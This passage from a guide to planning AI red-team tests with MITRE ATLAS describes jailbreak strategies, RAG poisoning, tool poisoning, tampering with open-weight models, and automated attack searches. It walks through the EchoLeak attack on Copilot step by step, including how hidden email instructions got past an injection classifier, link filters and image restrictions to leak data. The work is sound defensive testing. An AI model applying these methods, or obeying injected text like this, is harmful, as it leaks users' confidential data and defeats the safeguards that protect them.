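- disguising the request through encoding or translation
- presenting compliance as necessary for the user's task
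- ending the prompt with a word of agreement, such as "sure"

A tester who has tried only role play has tried one of the nine strategies and none of the automated methods that search for jailbreaks at scale. The plan should name the strategies because the technique number alone doesn't distinguish them.

Extracting the system prompt is usually a step towards another attack. An attacker may learn from it which requests the operator has forbidden and which functions the model can call. Attackers also look for the special characters that separate the operator's text from the user's, so they can imitate those characters later. Operators sometimes regard the prompt as valuable property in itself.

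LLM Data Leakage is worth adding for most text models. According to MITRE, the leaked information may come from the training data, data sources connected to the model or other users. For a model with no connected data sources, the training data is the main concern.

One attack in this group requires no access to the victim's system. Models sometimes invent names of software packages. An attacker asks a model for packages, notes the ones that don't exist, and publishes malicious packages under those names. When the model later recommends one of them, a programmer who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. MITRE notes that different models have invented the same names, so a tester should check whether names invented by other models also appear in this product's answers.

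### Retrieval-augmented generation

Poisoning a retrieval system takes several steps, most of which have their own ATLAS entry. The attacker finds out which sources the system searches (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets), writes text that is likely to match a user's question (Retrieval Content Crafting), and places it where the system will index it (RAG Poisoning). When a user asks the question, the system retrieves the attacker's text and the model bases its answer on it.

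The text need not contain any instructions. If someone plants a document with the wrong bank details for a supplier, an assistant may repeat them to the accounts department. A filter that looks for commands would not catch this document, so the tester should plant both false facts and hidden instructions.

In False RAG Entry Injection, the attacker writes an ordinary document that contains a passage made to look like a separate search result. The system stores and fetches it as one document, but the model treats the passage as another document, possibly with an invented title, author and date. MITRE points out that this gets past tools that monitor the data, and that nobody can delete the false document directly because it exists only as part of the real one. The attacker may need to know how the system marks where each result begins, so a tester may have to look for those markers first.

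In RAG Credential Harvesting, an attacker uses the assistant to find passwords, without planting any text. Employees sometimes leave passwords in internal documents, and a retrieval system may index them by accident. Anyone who can question the assistant can then ask for them. The same access lets them collect other internal documents, which at the law firm could include case files they have no right to see.

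### Agents

When a model can call tools, a successful injection can let an attacker use it to read a database, run code or send a message, sometimes with tools that its users can't reach themselves. MITRE also describes agents that open another application through a special link. The application may then act even though it isn't one of the agent's tools, and the user may never see the usual request for confirmation. A tester who works only from the developer's list of tools would miss that route.

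Triggered injection suits agents that start work without a user prompting them. The attacker learns which event activates the agent, such as an incoming email or a new file, and uses that event to deliver the instructions. A test has to trigger the real event, because pasting the same text into a chat window tests direct injection instead.

Some changes outlast the attack, as a false memory does. Malicious text in a shared thread can affect everyone in it. MITRE gives the example of a Slack channel where one participant's message influences how an agent deals with the others. A changed configuration file affects every agent that uses it, and may switch off the requirement for human approval. After any of these attacks, the tester should open a new session, preferably as a different user, and check whether the effect remains.

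An agent can also receive malicious text by several routes, which have different labels:

| Where the malicious text comes from | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| A trusted data source that a harmless tool reads | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning |
| The victim's own public-facing application, such as a help desk | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| A website the attacker controls | Drive-by Compromise |
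| A malicious tool that falsifies its own results | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response |

All four may reach the model as the same text, but they need separate tests because different people can block them. For example, the help desk's owner can screen tickets but can't control a stranger's website. MITRE allows more than one label where the routes overlap, as when someone poisons a company database by submitting a help-desk ticket.

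Tool poisoning has two other forms. In one, the attacker hides instructions in the description that the model reads to learn what a tool does. The model may receive the descriptions of all its tools at once, so this can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. In the other, the attacker changes the tool's code. An email tool might send each message correctly but also blind-copy the attacker. This works without deceiving the model, and the model's replies will look normal, so the tester has to inspect what the tool sent.

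### One technique, several tactics

Like deleting files, jailbreaking a model can serve more than one tactic. MITRE links it to Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation, and Command and Control.

Suppose a dishonest employee at the law firm jailbreaks the email assistant. The same prompt might serve any of three tactics, depending on what he uses it for. If he makes the assistant reveal something that its safeguards protect, the tactic is Defense Evasion. If he makes it send emails that he isn't allowed to send, the tactic is Privilege Escalation, because he has gained new powers. If he makes it keep carrying out his orders, the tactic is Command and Control.

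A test of a bare text model can cover only the first case, because the model has no tools to send emails or carry out orders. So even if a supplier has tested a model for jailbreaks, much of the risk of an agent that uses it remains untested. The plan should list separately each combination of technique and tactic that the system makes possible.

Jailbreaks fit the Defense Evasion tactic only loosely. MITRE defines the tactic as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, whereas a jailbreak makes a model ignore its own safeguards, whether or not anyone notices. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK version of Defense Evasion into two tactics, but the July release of ATLAS still has a single one. A record that uses both catalogues should state which one each tactic comes from.

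### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run or change the model. Publishing the weights creates different problems for companies that download a copy and for anyone who relies on the model's safeguards.

A company may download an altered copy of a model. The attacker may have changed the weights so that the model gives false answers on one topic, as in PoisonGPT. They may also have added a component that changes the model's behaviour for certain inputs, or put malicious code in the model file. Some file formats allow this code to run as soon as the model loads.

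In July 2026, MITRE added an entry for changes to the template that turns a conversation into the model's input. Some formats, including GGUF, can store this template in the same file as the weights. An attacker who edits the template can insert hidden instructions into every conversation without changing the weights. Comparing only the weights with the originals would not reveal this edit, so the tester has to examine the whole file.

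The tester should also check how the copy reached the company. An attacker may take over an abandoned name on a public model hub, so that software still pointing to the old address downloads the attacker's files. An attacker may also publish a harmless model, wait until many people use it, and then release a malicious update. One Realized technique evades scanners with a deliberately damaged file that they can't read properly but that runs its malicious code before loading fails.

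Ordinary tests of behaviour give weak assurance that a model hasn't been altered. MITRE notes that an altered model may behave normally except on selected inputs, and a tester who doesn't know those inputs is unlikely to find them by chance. Comparing the model file with a trusted copy, if one exists, is a better test.

MITRE's LLM Jailbreak technique includes retraining a model to refuse less, editing its weights and removing its guardrails. An attacker with the weights can do these things on their own computer, where request limits and monitoring have no effect. Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to find out what it can do without its safeguards, as well as whether the safeguards resist clever prompts.

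### Image, audio and video models

ATLAS covers models that take images or audio as input much better than models that generate them. MITRE's entry on LLM Prompt Obfuscation describes instructions hidden in an image's pixels, a photograph's metadata and an audio file's tags. Another entry mentions instructions in scanned invoices and screenshots. Microsoft's test with text on an image fits this group.

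ATLAS has no entry specific to attacking an image, audio or video generator. All 32 entries tagged only Generative and Agentic concern language models or systems built around them, and 13 have "LLM" in their names. Six tests that a team might run on an image generator illustrate what is missing.

| Test | Nearest ATLAS entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a request until the generator makes a forbidden picture | LLM Jailbreak | Partial, because the definition covers only language models |
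| Making a fake picture of a real person | Generate Deepfakes | Partial, because it concerns what attackers do with such pictures |
| Getting back a private picture from the training data | Invert AI Model | Partial, because the method it describes relies on confidence scores, which image generators don't normally return |
| Sending requests that run up the operator's costs | Cost Harvesting | Good |
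| Planting harmful pictures in the training data | Training Data Poisoning | Good |
| Removing a hidden mark that identifies a picture as AI-made | None | None |

Both techniques that fit well also have the Predictive tag, so ATLAS best covers the attacks that generators share with other models. Its coverage is weakest for misuse of the generated pictures, which is probably what most people would worry about first.

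The deepfake entry shows the problem most clearly. MITRE describes people using generators to impersonate someone or fool an identity check. The victim is the person deceived or the company that runs the check, and the generator is only the attacker's tool. The entry doesn't cover ways to bypass a generator's rules against pictures of real people. MITRE also tags it Predictive and Enterprise but not Generative, so a team that filtered for generative systems would miss the entry closest to its concern.

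The same is largely true of audio and video. MITRE explains under Deepfake-Assisted Phishing that attackers can clone a voice from a few seconds of public recordings and use it in phone calls. A company that sells voice cloning would want to test whether its product accepts a stranger's recording without that person's consent, but ATLAS has no technique for this test beyond the general entries on deepfakes.

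A team testing a generator should therefore list its own harms and attacks first, then add ATLAS numbers where they fit. If it uses LLM Jailbreak for an image generator, it should note that it is applying the technique more broadly than ATLAS defines it. Where nothing fits, it should describe the problem clearly without a number rather than use a misleading label, as Microsoft did with the distressed user's conversation.

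ATLAS has one technique for harm outside the system, External Harms, with sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and user harm and for the theft of intellectual property. MITRE defines most of them in a sentence or two and doesn't distinguish between kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. A tester needs other categories for those, like the ones Microsoft's team uses for safety impacts.

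ATT&CK is the better source for ordinary software. ATLAS has 61 entries with the Enterprise tag, while the part of ATT&CK for company networks has 479 sub-techniques, not counting its top-level techniques. The ATLAS entry on stealing data by conventional means gives only a short description and refers readers to ATT&CK for the rest.

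## Turning the chosen techniques into a test plan

A test plan combines each ATLAS technique with an impact and an entry channel, which is the route the attacker's text takes to the model. The technique alone doesn't specify what a tester should send, by which route or how many times. Against the law firm's email assistant, "prompt injection" could mean hidden text in an email that makes the assistant leak a client's letters, or a typed command that makes it write threats. The assistant may resist one of these attacks but not the other.

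### From a list to a grid

Suppose the team has chosen six techniques. Text can enter through three channels: the chat box, an incoming email and a document in the store of case files. Working backwards from harm, the team has settled on five impacts:

- a client's letters reach someone who shouldn't see them
- someone obtains a password
- the assistant sends an email that nobody approved
- a lawyer receives false information
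- the assistant writes illegal or harmful content

Six techniques, three channels and five impacts make 90 cells, and each cell is one kind of test. At 50 runs per cell, the full plan would need 4,500 runs. But some cells describe attacks that can't happen or wouldn't hurt anyone, so the team removes those before testing.

| Technique | Cells left, out of 15 | What the team strikes out |
|---|---|---|
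| LLM Prompt Injection | 14 | False information by chat, because the user would only be deceiving himself |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | 14 | The same cell, for the same reason |
| LLM Jailbreak | 12 | False information by any channel, because the safeguards don't cover ordinary factual errors |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | 9 | False information and harmful content, because the tools only search files and send emails |
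| False RAG Entry Injection | 5 | Chat and email, because the assistant searches only the case files |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | 1 | Everything except passwords obtained by chat |

That leaves 55 cells and 2,750 runs. Each deletion depends on a fact about the product, so the plan should give the reason next to each deleted cell. If the firm later lets the assistant search old emails too, False RAG Entry Injection through email becomes possible and five cells must be added back.

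The rows overlap. A hidden instruction to forward a letter is both a prompt injection and a misuse of a tool. The team can record it under both techniques, but shouldn't count the same 50 runs as two separate tests.

The team can rank the remaining cells first by impact and then by how easily an attacker could reach the channel. Leaked letters are probably the firm's worst outcome, and 13 of the 55 cells lead to them. Four of those 13 come first because they use incoming email, for which an attacker needs only a lawyer's address. The team can break ties using ATLAS maturity levels.

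A run can also cause harm that the tester wasn't aiming for. Hidden text meant to extract a password might make the assistant forward a whole case file instead. The team should check every run for all five impacts.

### What 50 runs can show

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the result of a single run is often arbitrary, as Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi warn in *AVISE* (2026). Their testing framework lets users choose how many times to repeat each test, since each repeat takes computing time.

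The right number of runs depends on how rare a fault the team needs to find. If an attack has a chance p of working on any one run, it has a chance 1 − p of failing on that run and (1 − p)⁵⁰ of failing on all 50 independent runs.

If p is 2%, the chance that 50 runs all miss the fault is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If all 55 cells had a 2% fault and were run 50 times each, about 20 of them would show no sign of it.

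The same formula gives an upper limit on the true rate when no attack has worked. The team looks for the value of p at which 50 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 1 − 0.942 = 0.058

If the true success rate were above 5.8%, 50 runs would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. This 5.8% is called the 95% upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates it, here giving 6%. A single success in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

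To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 2% of runs, the team needs 149 runs. It can do that many for the worst impact by doing fewer for the others. For example, 149 runs for each of the 13 cells on leaked letters and 19 for each of the other 42 come to 2,735 runs, slightly fewer than the even plan. But after 19 runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. The firm might accept that uncertainty for rude answers but not for leaked passwords.

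This arithmetic assumes the runs are independent. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, 50 identical emails amount to one run. Even if its answers vary, 50 runs of one email test only that wording, which an attacker can change. Ten wordings sent five times each would represent the technique better, but the five repeats of a wording will tend to succeed or fail together, so the bound will be higher than 5.8%.

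### How tools carry out the plan

Few teams could send 2,750 attacks by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT moved Microsoft's red team from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. The tool lets the team try more kinds of attack and estimate how likely each failure is.

Microsoft's PyRIT has interchangeable parts that match the grid fairly closely. For a cell on leaked letters, a dataset supplies the goal, such as getting the assistant to forward a particular letter. A converter changes the form of the text, for example by translating it or putting it in a Word document, and testers can combine converters. The attack strategy determines whether PyRIT sends one message or holds a conversation that adapts to the replies. The target is whatever receives the text. A scorer judges the result, and a database stores the conversations and scores.

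The entry channel determines the target. To test indirect injection, PyRIT can first save the attacker's text in a storage account and then have the assistant read it. For the law firm, the first target would be a lawyer's mailbox.

PyRIT also has ready-made scenarios that bundle attacks, datasets and scoring. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists several, including scenarios for jailbreaks, leaks, scams and psychosocial harm. These scenarios save work, but the team still has to supply its own goals, because a general scenario for leaks doesn't specify which of the firm's letters are confidential.

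Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a summary of a podcast interview, recommends testing through the same screens customers use, so that testers reach the finished product instead of the bare model. This also keeps them from attacking the wrong version of the model.

Another tool, garak, sends a model prepared sets of prompts called probes and checks the answers with detectors. The probes carry labels from outside taxonomies. For example, AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a probe that tries to make a model reproduce the signature of a file used to test antivirus software. This probe has two AVID labels, one for information leaks and one for adversarial examples. A command-line option groups garak's results by AVID or OWASP category.

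A sample garak set-up in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* generates seven answers to each prompt. If all seven are safe, the true failure rate for that prompt could still be as high as 35%. Teams that keep such settings should treat a clean result on a single prompt as weak evidence of safety.

With promptfoo, a tester can use a one-line label to request every check for an ATLAS tactic, and there are similar labels for entries in the OWASP lists. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* maps 15 of the 16 tactics to checks and marks AI Model Access as a gap. Some mappings are loose. For example, ATLAS uses Resource Development for what attackers acquire or build before an attack, such as computers, but promptfoo's checks for that tactic test whether the model refuses to help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. A team should therefore start with its own grid and choose checks for each cell,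 using the labels only to find candidates.

MITRE has begun to supply tests as well as labels. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that simulate prompt injection attacks on an organisation's chatbot and let the tester swap the model. MITRE plans to connect the scripts to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers.

### An agent that plans and runs the tests

With most of these tools, a tester still has to choose the components and write code or settings. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (May 2026) describe an agent that does this work from a plain-language request. All three work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform. The agent can choose from more than 45 attack strategies, 450 transforms (which work like PyRIT's converters) and 130 scorers.

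The agent was tested on Llama Scout, a model from Meta's Llama 4 family, with 68 goals that concerned harmful content or bias. It used three attack strategies. Crescendo begins with harmless requests and escalates over a conversation. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and refines the rest. Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP) is a related search that uses a graph. The agent combined these strategies with four transforms and also ran them without a transform.

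Another model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The test took about three hours and included 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials in total. Nobody wrote any code for it. A full grid of goals, strategies and transform settings would have had 1,020 cells, so the agent's 674 attacks can't have covered them all. Comparisons between techniques may therefore involve different mixes of goals.

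Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, but their table of outcomes lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% seems to come from dividing 573 "findings" by 674 attacks. Those findings include 152 of low severity, and subtracting them leaves 421, the total number of full and partial jailbreaks. The platform therefore appears to have counted 152 refusals as successes, and without them the rate is 62%.

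The paper also gives rates for individual strategies and transforms.

| Strategy or transform | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Crescendo | 100% |
| GAP | 100% |
| TAP | 96% |
| Skeleton key (presents the request as permitted research or education) | 100% |
| Role play | 100% |
| No transform | 80% |
| Base64 | 75% |

The rates for the three strategies can't be shares of the 674 attacks, because figures between 96% and 100% can't average 85%. Each rate may instead be the share of goals reached by at least one of several attacks. The average number of trials per goal is more informative. It was 25.4 for TAP, 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for GAP.

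The comparison between transforms is useful for planning even if the exact success rates are doubtful. Giving the model a role or falsely claiming permission worked better than encoding the request, and encoding worked slightly worse than sending the request unchanged. A team that tested this model only with encodings would have underestimated the risk. But the study tested a text model directly, so it gives no success rates for hidden instructions in emails or for misuse of tools.

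### Searches that fill a grid

Dheekonda and colleagues took their goals from a prepared dataset. Some automated searches also vary the goals, and use a grid to keep the attacks diverse. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that without a grid or something similar, a search for the most harmful answer can keep selecting attacks from one effective family. The law firm might then end up with a hundred versions of the same role play.

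The method comes from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. Samvelyan and colleagues adapted it for attacks on language models in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). One side of their grid is the attack style, such as role play or slang, and the other is the type of risk, such as violent crime. Each cell holds the best prompt so far. The search repeats four steps:

1. Take a prompt from the grid.
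2. Have a language model rewrite it for a chosen style and risk.
3. Send the new prompt to the target.
4. Put it in the matching cell if a judge model prefers its result to that of the current prompt.

Later work changed different parts of this loop. *RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that the original limits diversity by keeping a single prompt per cell, and that comparing prompts in pairs becomes slow as their number grows. Its search writes several candidates at once, drops those that are too alike and scores each remaining one separately. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) classifies each attack by the style and risk it actually shows, since a model asked to write slang about violent crime may produce something else.

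*T-MAP* (2026) adapts the grid for agents. Each cell stores the prompt, the agent's tool calls and their results, and a judge model evaluates whether those calls achieved the attacker's goal. This would suit the email assistant, because its replies may not accurately report whether it forwarded a letter.

A grid can also make a search look more productive than it was. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) combined six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length into a grid of 216 cells. After 30 rounds, the search had filled 36 of them, or 17%. The best attack scored 0.4, which the paper classes as ambiguous and is below the 0.8 required for compliance. A filled cell therefore meant only that the search had found a prompt of that kind. An empty cell doesn't prove safety either, because the search may never have produced a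 suitable prompt.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* drops the fixed grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text. This could reveal a kind of attack that nobody listed in advance. But prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness, so a tester would still have to sort the results.

If a team finds an attack through one of these searches, it should measure the attack's success rate in new runs, because the search keeps the prompts with the best scores and some of those prompts scored well by chance.

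### Which techniques work best

Published success rates often don't show which technique is stronger, because researchers count success differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method produced 392 answers per goal, from which a scoring model picked one, and it succeeded if that answer was harmful. The second produced a single answer. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

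They also tested repetition by itself, sending 160 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scorers, but a test plan should still include the plain request as a control and try it as many times as the jailbreaks.

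Tests that use a fixed list of old attacks show little about how strong a defence is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Testers of the email assistant should therefore find out how the filter works and revise their attacks after each failure.

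Conversations that hide or gradually reveal their purpose are also strong candidates for testing on newer models. Lempinen and colleagues tested nine recently released models with an attack in which the user claims to be trying to prevent a crime, and all nine were vulnerable to some degree. Together with the Llama Scout results, this suggests giving long conversations and false roles more runs than encodings. The most effective techniques could well differ for another model, so a short trial of each one on the actual product is better evidence than any published ranking.

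### People and automated tests

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), also at Dreadnode, is the largest comparison in favour of automation. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles in which players attack a language model. Players who used any automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Within the automated group, players who used only automation solved 76.9%, and those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%.

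Part of the gap may come from the people involved. Someone who can write a program to attack a model probably knows more about models and may be more persistent. The way the sessions were sorted also contributes to the gap. Mulla and colleagues labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a player who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure. On some puzzles that called for creativity, successful manual players were about five times faster.

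Persistence clearly mattered. Only about 2% of individual attempts worked, yet players eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried.

Nasr and colleagues reached a different conclusion about people, describing human testers as the most effective source of attacks adapted to a particular defence. Between them, the more than 500 participants in their online competition beat the defences in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks beat none. The two results are compatible, because a crowd needs only one member to succeed, whereas Mulla and colleagues measured how often a typical player solved a puzzle.

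Programs can also invent useful attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested a library of attacks on Llama-3.1-70B. Attacks proposed by an AI agent succeeded 78% of the time, and human-made attacks 75%. The two together did better, although the paper gives their rate as 82% in one place and 86% in another. The combined result suggests that machines can add to a human list, but the three-point difference between the two sets is too small to show that machines invent better attacks.

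A sensible plan for the law firm would have people look for new attacks and software repeat them across the grid. People would also have to check the software's scores.

### How a plan can give the wrong answer

A faulty scorer can make the reported success rate too high or too low. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the average result:

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

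Suppose a scorer catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate is 2%, the reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the true rate is 60%, the reported rate is 56%, slightly too low. For this scorer, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is one in three, so the reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

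Most cells in the law firm's grid should have low success rates, so false alarms are the larger problem. Even if an attack never works, this scorer has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of its 50 runs. In 2,750 runs with no real successes, it would raise about 138 false alarms. That is few enough for people to read every flagged answer, and they should do so before anyone reports a finding. Missed successes are harder to find among thousands of apparent failures, so the team should also read a random sample of those failures.

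A scorer's overall accuracy doesn't show which way it errs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a scorer that is 80% accurate on each. The scorer reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different mistakes on each. Lempinen and colleagues report 92% accuracy for their scorer, but a team using it would still need to know its rates of misses and false alarms on the team's own product.

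The team can avoid some of these errors. PyRIT can require two conditions together, for example that the answer isn't a refusal and that a judge model detected violent content in it. Where the impact is an action, the team can check for it directly, for example by looking in the mail server's log to see whether the assistant sent a letter.

Badly chosen goals make the rate too high. The test of plain prompts used 160 requests that an earlier study had presented as harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. Answering the two harmless requests is not a failure, but the test would count each answer as a successful attack.

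Testing with single messages underestimates the rate if the fault appears only over a conversation, such as when planted instructions take effect in a later turn. The Llama Scout study doesn't show how large the error might be, because TAP and GAP, which refine a single prompt, did almost as well as the multi-turn Crescendo. In cells that test for such faults, each run should be a whole conversation. Fifty runs of ten messages each require 500 messages, so the plan needs a larger budget or fewer cells.

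Attacks missing from the grid also make the risk look too low, and adding runs to the existing cells doesn't fix this. If nobody listed calendar invitations as a channel, testing could produce zero successes in 2,750 runs while an attacker uses them every day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when testers have limited access or resources. The testers' backgrounds, their instructions and the model's access to tools can change what a test finds.

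The team can reserve perhaps a tenth of its budget for people to attack the assistant without using the grid. If one of them gets in through a calendar invitation, the grid gains a fourth channel and up to 30 new cells.

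## Recording an attack that takes several steps

When one of the planned runs succeeds, the team has to record how the attack worked. Microsoft's record has a single field for tactics, techniques and procedures, which is enough for a simple attack. MITRE's ATLAS case studies record longer attacks as a chain of steps, each with a tactic, a technique, a procedure of a sentence or two, and a link to the next step.

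In the burglary, the chain might be watching the house, forcing the window and carrying off the jewellery. A householder who reads the whole chain can see that an alert neighbour, a better catch or a safe might each have prevented the loss, whereas "forced window" alone suggests only a better catch.

The links are necessary because the ATLAS data file sorts steps by technique number. In the case below, the eleventh step comes first in the file and the first step comes fourth. But a link doesn't always mean one step caused the next. MITRE's record of the ChatGPT plugin leak has a link from the theft of the conversation to the misuse of a second plugin, although the misuse was just something else the same prompt could do.

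### An email that made Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. It uses RAG to answer employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. ATLAS case AML.CS0059 describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, could make Copilot leak data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. MITRE calls the case EchoLeak, the flaw's common name, and links it to CVE-2025-32711.

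Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June, when Goldman (2025) reported it in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. MITRE classes the case as an exercise and notes no evidence of a real attack.

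The table follows MITRE's record, in which each step leads to the next. MITRE numbers the steps from S00 to S11.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | The researchers wrote instructions that looked like ordinary business text |
| 2 | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | They put the instructions in an email that Copilot was likely to retrieve |
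| 3 | Resource Development | Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079) | They set up a web server to receive the data |
| 4 | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | They sent the email to a Microsoft 365 user |
| 5 | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | The harmless-looking wording avoided suspicion |
| 6 | Persistence | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Copilot's retrieval system took in the email automatically |
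| 7 | Execution | Triggered prompt injection (AML.T0051.002) | The user asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions |
| 8 | Collection | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | Copilot looked up sensitive data that the user had access to |
| 9 | Defense Evasion | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | Copilot's answer concealed the email's role and used a form of link that the filter missed |
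| 10 | Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | The user's software tried to load an image whose address contained the data |
| 11 | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | A Microsoft Teams service passed the request to the researchers' server |
| 12 | Impact | External Harms (AML.T0048) | A real attack could have exposed confidential business data |

The discoverers' account, Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), explains why several of these steps worked. Copilot retrieves text that resembles the user's question, so it would rarely fetch a short email on a single topic. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that covered several everyday workplace subjects. Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection let the email through because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned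 AI.

The researchers needed three attempts to get the data out. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links to outside websites but missed a less common way of writing them, so the researchers could show the user a link with the data in its address. The user had to click that link to send the data, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which the browser loads automatically. This failed at first because the page's content security policy limits the addresses from which the browser may load images.

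The researchers therefore looked for a permitted Microsoft address that would fetch an outside page on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did the same without requiring an invitation.

### Where defenders could have broken the chain

The label "prompt injection" describes step 7. A defender who had only that label would probably try to improve the classifier or train the model to ignore instructions in emails. A defender who had the full chain would have more options, several of which are the responsibility of people who don't work on the model.

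| Step | What could have stopped it | Who could have done it | Ordinary web or email security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Blocking the email | The customer's mail administrator | Yes |
| 5 | A better injection classifier | Copilot's developers | No |
| 6 | Keeping outside email out of answers about internal matters | Copilot's developers | Partly, as a form of access control |
| 7 | Marking outside text as material to read, not obey | Copilot's developers | No |
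| 8 | Limiting the data that Copilot looks up when outside text is present | Copilot's developers | Partly, as a form of access control |
| 9 | Recognising every form of link | Developers of the output filter | Yes |
| 10 | Refusing to load outside images | Developers of the chat display | Yes |
| 11 | Stopping the Teams service from fetching any address it receives | Developers of Teams | Yes |

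Nobody at the victim's company could have stopped steps 1 to 3, which took place elsewhere. They had little more chance of stopping step 4, because the email contained only plain text that resembled normal business. Ravia believes that no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress customers' helplessness, but Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, which is consistent with the claim.

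Steps 9 to 11 are mostly a web security problem. Reddy and Gujral match step 11 to server-side request forgery, the same type of weakness that Microsoft's testers found in the video application. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had already seen attackers use the same method of theft, hiding private data in link addresses, in a dozen products. The ChatGPT plugin leak also ended with an image that carried a conversation to the attacker's server. In that attack, the victim had to ask ChatGPT to open the attacker's web page, whereas Copilot fetched the email without such a request.

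Without running experiments, Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against the parts of the attack. They predict that four would stop the automatic theft: a list of permitted addresses, a stricter content security policy, a proxy that loads only approved images, and human review of outside content. They expect the other four to fail, including a rule that Copilot answers from internal sources by default.

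The mark against that rule is hard to accept. Elsewhere in the paper, Reddy and Gujral write that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems right, because none of the later steps can happen if the email never reaches the model. But the rule would also block legitimate requests, such as a lawyer asking the firm's assistant how a new client's email affects a draft contract.

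Some fixes are also more certain to work than others. A better classifier only lowers the success rate of hidden instructions, so an attacker who sends enough emails may still get through. If the chat display never loads outside images, none of those emails can leak data through an image.

However, the attacker may have another route. If Microsoft had repaired only the Teams service, the SharePoint version would still have worked on anyone who accepted the invitation. If it had blocked all outside images, the clickable link would still have worked. A filter that recognised every form of link and image would have stopped all three versions. MITRE's record includes only the Teams route, so a defender who relied on it alone could fix step 11 and leave the other two routes open. A record should list the alternatives the testers found, even if they used only one.

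The chain is also hard to investigate. The email instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image, with nothing to connect it to the sender. A log of the documents Copilot used for each answer would have helped investigators trace the theft, though it wouldn't have prevented it.

### A prompt that ends in code execution

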